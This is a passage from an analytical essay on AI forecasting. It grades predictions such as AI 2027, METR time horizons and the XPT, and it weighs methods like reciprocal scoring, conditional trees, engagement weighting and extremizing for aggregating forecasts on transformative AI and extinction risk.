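On another LEAP question, AI progress reached or nearly reached the panel's median year-end forecasts within weeks. In the survey that opened on April 20, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year at 80% reliability. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

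The experts' median implies that the horizon would double about every seven months. The 4.5-month doubling time from *AI 2027*, published a year earlier, would have given a forecast of about 5.5 hours. Advice to "extrapolate the trend" is therefore incomplete, since different stretches of the same data can give very different answers.

By November, horizons were growing even faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. These results are for 50% reliability on a new and harder set of tasks, so they can't be used directly to resolve LEAP's question. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate from its value in May, it would have reached about 10.6 hours by November 20, three times the panel's medians. It needed to grow by only a tenth to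 pass the experts' median. At the same rate, it would have reached eight hours in early October 2026. The median superforecaster expected that in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

Time horizons are an imperfect measure of progress, however. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their lengths are how long they would take someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A trend fitted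 to models in the easy range would have made fast progress later seem more likely than it was. This doesn't explain the errors in LEAP's forecasts, which start at 1.5 hours, beyond that range.

### *AI 2027* so far

*AI 2027* is the easiest of the deep studies to grade because it attached dates and numbers to its story. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast AI has actually progressed relative to the scenario. At a pace of 65%, a change that took 6.5 months in the scenario took 10 months in reality.

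| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified at 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue at $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| A $500 billion valuation in June | OpenAI reached it by October |
| Leading company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

The authors' overall figure of 65% depends on how they averaged the 15 numerical predictions. Treating all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. But 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace, and the authors thought equal treatment gave it too much weight. They averaged the categories instead, and it counts in their favour that they chose a method that lowered their grade.

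Progress in coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from the group's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve on the graph the group first published, which contained an error. The first comparison is a fair test of the model, but the second is the fair test of what the group told readers in April 2025, because they saw the graph.

Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up, including coding agents that did useful work and personal assistants that few people adopted. These descriptions are weaker evidence than the numerical forecasts because the scenario's authors graded them by judgement. The authors also admit that some were easy to get right. For example, when the scenario came out, companies already had written specifications for how their models should behave.

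Outside reviewers have reached similar conclusions about the pace, with different emphasis. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, judges that the predictions for the middle of that year were "substantially vindicated" and only about a month late. But the scenario was published in April, so a prediction for August was made only four months ahead. If four months of predicted progress took five, progress ran at 80% of the predicted pace. At that pace, events forecast for the end of 2027 would happen about eight months late.

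A review by Second Thoughts highlighted a much lower grade, 17%, for how much AI was speeding up research. One of the scenario's authors replied that the grade was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The scenario had started too high, so a year of real progress barely brought AI up to its starting point. The author also noted that revenue was ahead of the prediction.

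At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than happening within 2027. The group moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

Nine months later, in November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on a different measure, AI's contribution to the speed of research. They based this on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

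Judged by time horizons, the scenario instead looks too fast. The group's April 2025 model, run at the scenario's speed, gives an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report is for 50% reliability, and a model's 80% horizon is shorter. Even if the 80% horizon were also 27 hours, reaching 120 would take nearly eight months at the current rate, until about the middle of July 2027. The new tasks are harder, which may account for some of the gap, but a fair grader could call the scenario either five months too slow or at least six months too fast, depending on the measure.

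Other forecasts have mixed records too. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) finds three of its major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong one was that openly available models would fade. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions carry no probabilities, we can't tell whether this 48% hit rate is excellent, as it would be for long shots, or poor, as it would be for near-certainties.

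### How many separate tests?

The XPT's four AI outcomes are weaker evidence in the experts' favour than they seem, because the same improvements in language models lay behind all four. If the outcomes were unrelated, we could multiply each group's four probabilities together, and the experts' product would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But when m questions have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they carry about as much information as m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent questions. With a correlation of 0.7, which is only a guess, the four questions are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and the ratio falls from 65 to about 4.

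The other comparisons have the same problem. FrontierMath, OSWorld and METR's tasks test roughly the same models, and several of the 2025 results depended on a single advance, training models to reason at length before answering. LEAP's two misses and the late surprise for *AI 2027* both reflect the acceleration of 2026. Even on a generous count, the forecasts resolved since 2022 cover perhaps four separate developments: the improvement of language models up to 2024, the arrival of reasoning models, the jump in revenue, and the 2026 acceleration. A forecaster could have done well on all four just by assuming that AI would keep beating expectations.

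The groups also answered different questions at different times. The XPT's forecasters made their predictions before ChatGPT was released, AI Digest's readers made theirs afterwards, and *AI 2027* came later still. Each group had more recent progress to learn from than the one before, so the improvement from the XPT to the AI Digest survey is weak evidence of whether tournaments or surveys work better.

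The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030, and they may also provide little evidence about whether superforecasters or experts are more accurate. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only slightly more than the experts, 99% against 91%.

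## Can anyone tell now whose long-range forecasts to trust?

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, and even waiting until then might not show whose forecasts were better. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to compare them. If it doesn't, the XPT's superforecasters will score only very slightly better than its AI experts, because both groups thought extinction unlikely.

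A funder who is choosing forecasters today therefore has to judge them by something other than the outcome.

### Accuracy on short-term questions

The obvious approach is to trust the forecasters who have been most accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether such forecasters in the XPT had a distinctive view of the future. It sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

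The more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so selecting them would not have changed the panel's estimates much. Short-term skill could still be useful for long-range forecasting. Even if it carried over fully, accuracy and worry would be uncorrelated if less skilled forecasters overestimated the risk as often as they underestimated it.

The test could also have missed a real relationship between skill and worry, because a score based on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill. Luck probably matters a lot here, since many participants answered only some of the 38 questions. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25). With 150 participants, chance alone often produces correlations that large. A true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3, which the test would probably have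 detected, so the result counts against a strong relationship.

Short-term accuracy is more useful for ruling out forecasters than for choosing whom to trust. On the resolved questions, a typical member of an educated public sample would have ranked near the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. That is a good reason to prefer the panel to a random crowd, but there is no such gap in accuracy between the panel's worried members and its sceptics. A score based only on AI questions might favour the worried side, because the experts did better on those. But it would rest on four closely related outcomes, which are too few to rely on.

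### Old forecasts that have come due

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, by Luke Muehlhauser, examines past forecasting exercises with horizons of at least ten years for evidence of whether anyone is good at long-range forecasting. It concludes that we can learn very little from them.

Many of the old forecasts are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer would count. Others are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the sources that researchers later found had no figures for that exact year. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so their hit rates are weak evidence of their skill.

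Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with the most prominent forecasting studies had ever checked the forecasts, which suggests that the forecasters had little reason to try hard. Few studies allow a comparison with a simple rule, such as extending a trend. Almost none can show why one method did better than another, because researchers didn't assign the methods at random.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) avoids several of these problems. It scores forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Participants gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders.

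Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than everyone else on the nuclear questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border conflicts had no advantage on the border questions, scoring 0.097 against 0.092. The proliferation specialists' advantage grew with the horizon. According to *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up article, their 25-year forecasts would correctly rank a country that went nuclear above one that didn't about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for everyone else's.

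Most people finished the nuclear questions in about an hour, or roughly a minute for each probability, so the specialists' advantage probably came from what they had learned during their careers, not from time spent on the questions. If the same is true of AI, the funder should care more about how much a forecaster already knows than about how many hours the contract pays for.

The evidence is thin, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed status, so the specialists' record depends on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that change slowly, to make success possible, and TAI would be a much more sudden change.

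The funder would also need to know whether AI is more like nuclear proliferation or more like borders. In this study, the specialists who were ahead at five years were the ones still ahead at 25. If that held for AI, the experts' better short-term record on AI benchmarks would be a reason to trust their long-range forecasts too, but two subjects aren't enough to establish a pattern.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

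| Horizon | Proliferation specialists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used one by 2022, so the specialists have the better record. But their record doesn't help anyone forecast the risk up to 2047 or 2097, because at those horizons the two groups nearly agree. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, with 0.85 against 0.73. People who give a catastrophe a very low probability, whether from AI or nuclear war, have the best scores every year until it happens.

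### Predicting other forecasters

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes supplementing ordinary scores with a test of how well people predict other forecasters' judgements. Its main example is reciprocal scoring, introduced in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

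Suppose two teams of three estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each person receives $100 minus $1 times the square of the gap in percentage points.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Other team's median | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1% | 3% | $96 |
| Team A | 4% | 3% | $99 |
| Team A | 10% | 3% | $51 |
| Team B | 2% | 4% | $96 |
| Team B | 3% | 4% | $99 |
| Team B | 12% | 4% | $36 |

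The organiser can pay everyone this week. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why the scheme might reward accuracy. If every team expects the others to aim for the truth, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to agree on.

Forecasters under reciprocal scoring could also agree on an estimate that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one of them will always do the modelling, the other two can win only by doing it too. Reciprocal scoring can therefore get a whole panel to work hard, but the organiser first has to find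 some people who would do so anyway.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, less than four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups, which were offered prizes for accuracy, prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or prizes awarded by lottery. People trying to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups were more accurate than the lottery group. Rewarding accuracy worked slightly better on a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible.

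This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can motivate people. However, the superforecasters in the experiment were competing for their own accuracy prizes, which gave them a reason to try to predict the real outcomes. On a question about 2100, everyone is trying to predict everyone else's forecasts, so the whole group could drift away from the truth without anyone losing money.

The same paper's second study shows that teams can agree and still be badly wrong. In August 2020, two separate teams of strong forecasters estimated how much various policies would reduce US deaths from COVID-19. They ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecasts were 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The actual figures were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in just the first nine months of 2021.

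In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts for years after 2030 and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The fifth of superforecasters who predicted others' answers most accurately put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The experts who predicted others' answers best also tended to be less worried than other experts.

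If people who predict other people's opinions well also predict events well, the lower figure deserves more weight. Some evidence links the two skills on short-term questions, but nobody knows whether the link holds for forecasts about 2100. The lower figure is also the median of only about 18 people, and it has other explanations. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may know what their colleagues think. The most worried participants also tended to overestimate how worried others were, which lowered their reciprocal scores whether or not they were right about AI.

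The more serious objection is that forecasters can earn less for being right when most others are wrong. In the example above, the person who said 10% earned $51 and could have earned $100 by saying 3%, even if 10% was the better forecast. If the XPT had used reciprocal scoring for its question about the Mathematical Olympiad, anyone who correctly expected AI to reach gold by July 2025 would have scored best by hiding that opinion.

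Karger and colleagues recognise that forecasters may ignore information that they think the other team lacks. They recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. A large team is more likely to find facts that anyone could find, but that doesn't help a forecaster whose evidence is confidential or who has interpreted public evidence better than everyone else.

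When researchers surveyed participants in the COVID-19 study, 7 of the 19 who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though the average difference was only about 15%. The XPT removed this temptation by asking for people's own forecasts separately, but the reciprocal score then gave them no reward for getting those forecasts right.

### Letting a panel decide what happened

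Some long-range questions are hard to score because people may disagree about whether the event has happened. For AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute handles this by asking when most of LEAP's panellists will agree that it exists. This avoids the problems of a checklist like Metaculus's, but forecasters have to predict both the technology and the panel's opinion of it. The panel may also disband before AGI arrives.

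The institute itself misreported the answers to a similar question. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but it is a predicted share of the panel's votes.

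A forecaster's best answer can differ a lot from their real probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 15% = 30%, which is 1.5 times their real probability. Someone who was sure that 30% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario whatever happened would also answer 30%.

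After another reader spotted the mistake, titotal worked through its consequences and discussed them with the institute, which corrected the report. The experts' 28% for the slow scenario is also a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Even with the correction, we don't know how respondents understood the question. At least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it, and others probably did too, because the scenario descriptions ran to several pages.

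The institute had sensible reasons for its wording. It wanted a question it could eventually score, and a stubborn panellist who will call any future "rapid" can still make a useful prediction about everyone else. titotal proposed asking people for their own probabilities as well as their predictions about the panel. This would add little work and show when someone expects the panel to get it wrong.

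### Finding earlier tests

Questions that resolve by 2030 can test beliefs about 2100 earlier, if organisers can find ones that matter enough to the long-term forecast. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible questions by "value of information", which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their long-term forecast.

In a simplified example, a forecaster who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 1% considers three events that could happen by 2030:

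| Event | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes another benchmark | 50% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.2 points |
| AI causes serious harm | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 0.9 points |
| AI briefly seizes a country | 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 0.1 points |

The serious harm is the best choice because it is reasonably likely and informative. The seizure would change the forecast most if it happened, but it is so unlikely that it is barely worth asking about. The benchmark is easy to ask about but would reveal little.

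McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly experts on AI and existential risk, and turned their suggestions into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answers would change their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

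One of the most informative questions was whether AI systems would severely restrict people's rights in some country by 2030. Preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election would count, as would asset freezes affecting at least 1% of the population for more than a year. For the superforecasters, this question had 3.55% of the maximum possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best of the popular questions. Despite this improvement, the answer would still leave them with most of their uncertainty about extinction.

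These values are also only the opinions of eight people, who made difficult estimates very quickly. If they are wrong about how AI could cause extinction, they may be wrong about which early events matter.

Questions like this can still help a funder decide whom to trust. Suppose worried forecasters give the event a 20% chance and sceptics give it 2%. If it happens, the evidence favours the worried forecasters by ten to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the sceptics by only about 1.2 to one (98 to 80), so the funder should change their mind very little. Either result tests only the early part of each side's view, because someone could be right about how governments will use AI in 2030 and wrong about whether AI will eventually kill everyone.

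Asking for conditional forecasts in advance also lets us test whether people are honest with themselves. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking after 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as they had said they would. A sceptic may say today that a particular event would raise their estimate fivefold, then see it happen and find reasons not to change the estimate. The funder would then have good reason to trust that person less, 70 years before anyone could score the forecast itself.

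## Does giving engaged forecasters more weight improve the result?

A funder who can't tell whose long-range forecasts to trust still has to turn a panel's answers into one number. Counting everyone equally treats a person who answered in ten minutes like a person who studied the question for a week. Engagement weighting instead gives more influence to forecasters who show more effort. The general formula is a weighted average of log-odds:

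L = Σ wᵢ ln[pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)] / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is person i's probability and wᵢ is their weight. The combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). With equal weights, the formula gives the geometric mean of odds.

### Five forecasts weighted by hours

Suppose the five people in the earlier example, who answered 1%, 2%, 3%, 20% and 30%, had spent 2, 2, 2, 40 and 40 hours on the question.

| Weights | Combined probability | Equivalent number of equally weighted people |
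|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.5% | 5 |
| Hours, but nobody counts more than three times as much as anyone else | 11% | 3.9 |
| Square root of hours | 14% | 3.3 |
| Hours | 21% | 2.3 |
| Only people who spent at least 10 hours | 25% | 2 |

The last column, (Σw)²/Σw², shows how many equally weighted forecasters would give the same amount of averaging. If a funder pays five people and weights their forecasts by hours, their errors cancel about as much as those of two equally weighted forecasters.

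By contrast, a weighted median stays at 3% until each 40-hour forecaster counts 1.5 times as much as a two-hour forecaster, and then jumps to 20%.

If people's errors are independent and nobody is biased, the best weight for each person is inversely proportional to the variance of their error. Weighting by hours therefore assumes that 20 times the work cuts the variance to a twentieth, and weighting by the square root of hours assumes that it cuts it to between a quarter and a fifth. Both assumptions are optimistic. In the invented comparison of a quick crowd with a careful panel, the standard deviations were 1.5 and 1.0, so a careful forecaster should get (1.5/1.0)² = 2.25 times the weight of a quick one. With that weighting, the combined forecast here is about 9%. If the two 40-hour forecasters have also read the same reports, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, each should get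 only 1.4 times the weight, and the combined forecast falls to 7%. So even if long study makes people much more accurate, the best estimate may be much closer to the equal-weight forecast than to the one weighted by hours.

### What the weights could measure

Hours are hard to verify, so if forecasters know that reporting more of them brings influence, anyone who wants the public to worry more or less about AI has a reason to exaggerate. Weighting forecasters by hours also penalises efficient people. In the earlier example about a virus, the one person who looked up the genetic sequence in a database may have spent less time than the nine who reasoned from its length. A judge who read all ten rationales would have seen at once whose answer to use, but judges cost money and may favour arguments they already agree with.

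An organiser could instead measure engagement by counting updates. On Metaculus, however, a forecaster can reaffirm an old forecast by pressing a button, so an update may take only a second. If the weights ignore when forecasts were made, forecasters who had newer information can also appear more skilled than they are, a problem that Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) discuss.

Past accuracy and test questions measure results rather than effort. An organiser can also set a minimum level of effort, such as reading one long report, and give equal weight to everyone who meets it. This is the simplest scheme to explain, but a small difference in effort can decide whether a person gets full weight or none.

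### Methods with a track record

The Good Judgment Project tested weighting on a large scale. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or to polls, where they gave probabilities alone or in teams. Over 261 geopolitical events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. Team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long questions, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting distant events, although even the long questions lasted only months.

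*Crowd Prediction Systems* reports how much a similar formula improved accuracy on 136 questions in the project's last season, measured by a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecasters | Simple average | Full formula |
|---|---|---|
| 430 ordinary forecasters in teams | 0.228 | 0.203 |
| 139 elite forecasters in teams | 0.166 | 0.156 |

The formula cut the error by 11% for the ordinary forecasters and 6% for the elite ones. But a simple average of the elite group's forecasts was much better than the most sophisticated average of the ordinary group's, even though the ordinary group was three times as large. The funder's choice of forecasters therefore probably matters more than how it weights them. The study also found no real difference between averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds after fitting the rest of the formula.

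In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen got larger gains by weighting people in proportion to their contribution, meaning how much they improved the crowd's score. Anyone who made it worse gets no weight. These are the results on 104 questions about current events, converted to the usual Brier scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all 1,233 people | 0.164 |
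| Simple average of the 420 who had answered at least 10 questions | 0.163 |
| The 420, weighted by their own past scores | 0.227 |
| Simple average of the 220 with positive contributions | 0.135 |
| The 220, weighted by contribution | 0.117 |

Choosing which forecasters to include produced 60% of the gain over the simple average of all 420 forecasters, and weighting them differently produced the other 40%. When Budescu and Chen applied the method to 90 later questions, recalculating the weights as each question resolved, it beat the simple average on 71 of them.

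Weighting by people's own past scores made the forecast much worse, which seems to contradict the Good Judgment Project's experience. This may be because forecasters on this site chose their own questions, so someone could build an excellent record by picking easy ones. The project standardised its accuracy scores, which should remove much of that advantage. Budescu and Chen add that when nearly everyone does well on a question, or nearly everyone does badly, individual scores are a poor guide to who knows more. Contribution weights favour people who are right when the crowd is wrong.

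However, contribution weights did worse than a simple average on the later questions about the economy. In a separate test on European economic growth, neither the weighted nor the unweighted average of professional forecasts beat assigning every possible range the same probability. Budescu and Chen conclude that there was little knowledge for any method to extract. Chen similarly finds, in *Contribution weighted model*, that the method works best when training or teamwork has given the crowd some expertise. Weighting would therefore do little to improve TAI forecasts if no forecaster knows much about when TAI will arrive.

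Contribution weights need dozens of resolved questions. Roger Cooke's "classical model" avoids this by testing experts on questions from their own field whose answers only the organiser knows. For each quantity, an expert typically gives a value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Experts earn weight if the true answers fall inside and outside the ranges between these values about as often as the stated probabilities imply, and if the ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Very poorly calibrated experts can get no weight. According to Budescu and Chen, two reviews found that Cooke's weights generally beat both equal weights and the best single expert. They also cite Soll and Larrick's warning that such weights tend to concentrate on a few people, which is risky when the test questions differ from the real ones.

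A test of this kind would suit a panel on AI better than a count of hours. Some XPT forecasters predicted future chip prices higher than those buyers were already paying, and one test question about current prices would have quickly identified them. Such a test would be less useful for showing who understands how AI will affect the economy in the 2040s. A panel could include questions about how long earlier technologies took to spread, but an expert who knew that history might still be wrong to expect AI to repeat it.

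### What Metaculus does now

Metaculus used to publish a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with better records and pushed the result away from 50%. It was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary Community Prediction. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports Brier scores of 0.107 against 0.108. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* finds a somewhat bigger gap over all questions, 0.122 against 0.127, and says the difference can be larger in some categories, including AI. In most of the comparisons where small groups of top-ranked forecasters failed to beat the Community Prediction, the Metaculus Prediction did beat it.

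Metaculus has treated the weighted version as obsolete since November 2024, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes the Community Prediction without mentioning skill. The Community Prediction does give recent forecasts more weight, which rewards people who keep returning to a question. Under the formula Metaculus has used, the nth-oldest forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest 12 hold about half the total weight. A person who reaffirms an unchanged forecast every week has far more influence than one who spent a month on the question last year and hasn't returned.

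### Gains from accuracy and gains from effort

The Good Judgment Project weighted forecasters by their accuracy, how often they updated and how much time they spent on the platform. The researchers fitted the weights to earlier seasons, so effort could have received a large weight. In the ordinary teams, the most accurate forecaster ended up with about 16 times the weight of a middling one. *Crowd Prediction Systems* describes the weights other than accuracy as "of secondary importance".

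Budescu and Chen also had some crude measures of engagement. How much people helped the crowd had little correlation with the time they spent reading the news or with their ratings of their own knowledge. Restricting the crowd to people who had answered at least 10 questions improved the Brier score by only 0.001.

Some of the benefit of complicated formulas comes from favoring recent forecasts and correcting typical miscalibration, rather than from forecasters' effort or skill. On 899 Metaculus questions, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* finds that giving recent forecasts more weight improved the average probability's Brier score from 0.138 to 0.122. That is about three times the gap between Metaculus's own weighted and unweighted forecasts. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner et al. (2014) improved on a simple average by 26.7% by correcting everyone's forecasts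 for typical overconfidence or underconfidence and then averaging the log-odds. A more complex version that allowed for differences between people raised the gain to only 28.2%.

This evidence gives little support for weighting forecasters by hours, but it doesn't rule it out. If effort makes people more accurate, their track records already reflect that, so hours will add little to a formula that includes those records. Nobody has a relevant record on TAI, so hours might be a useful substitute there, and the studies linking effort to accuracy give some reason to expect this. General news reading is also a weak proxy for studying one question closely. None of these formulas weighted people by the hours they had spent on the particular question, so a funder who did this for TAI would be using an untested method on questions that won't resolve for years.

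### Extremizing

Many weighted aggregates include a final step called extremizing, which pushes the combined probability away from 50%. *Aggregating Forecasts*, a set of teaching notes, argues that if three students each put the chance of an interest rate cut at 75%, the best combined forecast is probably above 75%.

Suppose all three students began at 50% and each moved to 75% after finding different evidence. Each piece of evidence tripled the odds, so anyone who had seen all three would have odds of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 to 1, or 96%. Averaging gives 75% because it doesn't combine the separate pieces of evidence. The average would be correct if all three students had read the same article.

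The usual formula turns an aggregate p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

This multiplies the log-odds by a. Setting a to 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and setting it to 3 turns the students' 75% into 96%. With a = 2, the equal-weight forecast in the five-person example falls from 5.5% to about 0.3%, and the forecast weighted by hours falls from 21% to about 7%.

Extremizing has a good record on short-term questions. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) finds that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, whereas more complex methods also make better use of forecasters' information. On the 899 Metaculus questions, extremizing the average probability improved its score from 0.138 to 0.127. The Good Judgment Project set *a* to 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones. For a market of elite forecasters, 1.32 would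 have improved the score from 0.173 to 0.161, though 1.75 would have worked best.

AI forecasters benefit from similar corrections. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Phan and colleagues improved a Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934 with Platt scaling, which can stretch all the log-odds and also shift them up or down. But the same review finds that, among winning bots in an autumn 2025 survey, capping the highest and lowest probabilities was the practice most strongly associated with doing better, which suggests that stretching forecasts helps only up to a point.

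The reasons for extremizing are much weaker on questions about TAI. Forecasters who have all read Carlsmith and watched the same benchmarks are more like students who read the same article. The formula also takes 50% as the starting point, which makes little sense for a catastrophe with no precedent. Suppose two people begin by giving an AI catastrophe a 1% chance, and each finds separate evidence that raises this to 5.5%. Together, their evidence justifies about 25%. The formula with a = 2 would lower the forecast to 0.3%, because it moves any forecast below 50% closer to zero, even when both people found evidence that the catastrophe was more likely.

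On the XPT's questions about four AI advances that later happened, extremizing with a = 2 would have worsened the superforecasters' Brier score from 0.82 to 0.96 and the experts' from 0.58 to 0.76. Four closely related outcomes can't settle whether extremizing helps on AI questions, but they don't support using it here. A correction fitted to older AI questions might not have helped either. Metaculus users had expected too many AI developments in the years before ChatGPT, so a formula trained on their errors would have lowered forecasts just before AI progress started to exceed them.

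Some small probabilities may be too high, and members of the public drastically lowered their estimates of the probability of human extinction after seeing examples of rare events. That is a good reason to show panellists such examples and ask again, but the funder can't use it to choose a value for a.

### Engagement and prior concern

People who think AI may kill everyone are more likely to spend their free time reading about it than people who find the idea silly. Giving more weight to forecasters who put in more effort can therefore introduce the same selection effect that makes expert panels hard to interpret, even if all that study was honest and useful.

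Giving engaged forecasters more weight can change a panel's forecast even if engagement changes nobody's mind. Suppose 10 members of a 50-person panel put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the other 40 put it at 1%. With equal weights, the geometric mean of their odds gives a forecast of 1.9%. The organiser then offers everyone a week of optional study. Eight members of each group accept, and none of them changes their forecast. If the organiser now counts only those who studied, the panel's forecast rises to 4.8%, because the more worried group makes up half of those counted instead of a fifth.

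Whether giving engaged forecasters more weight raises or lowers a forecast depends on the question. At Samotsvety, giving more weight to the members who were most involved in effective altruism before joining would raise the forecast of an AI takeover, but not the forecast of TAI by 2100.

The effect of weighting by effort also depends on which hours count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project on AI risk, the sceptics put in more hours than the concerned participants, most of whom already worked in the field. The table uses each group's final median as the forecast of every member, 0.12% for the 11 sceptics and 20% for the 11 concerned participants. Its last row assumes that each concerned participant had done 1,000 relevant hours before the project and each sceptic 50.

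| Hours counted | Weight of a concerned participant | Weight of a sceptic | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Hours on the project | 30 | 80 | 0.5% |
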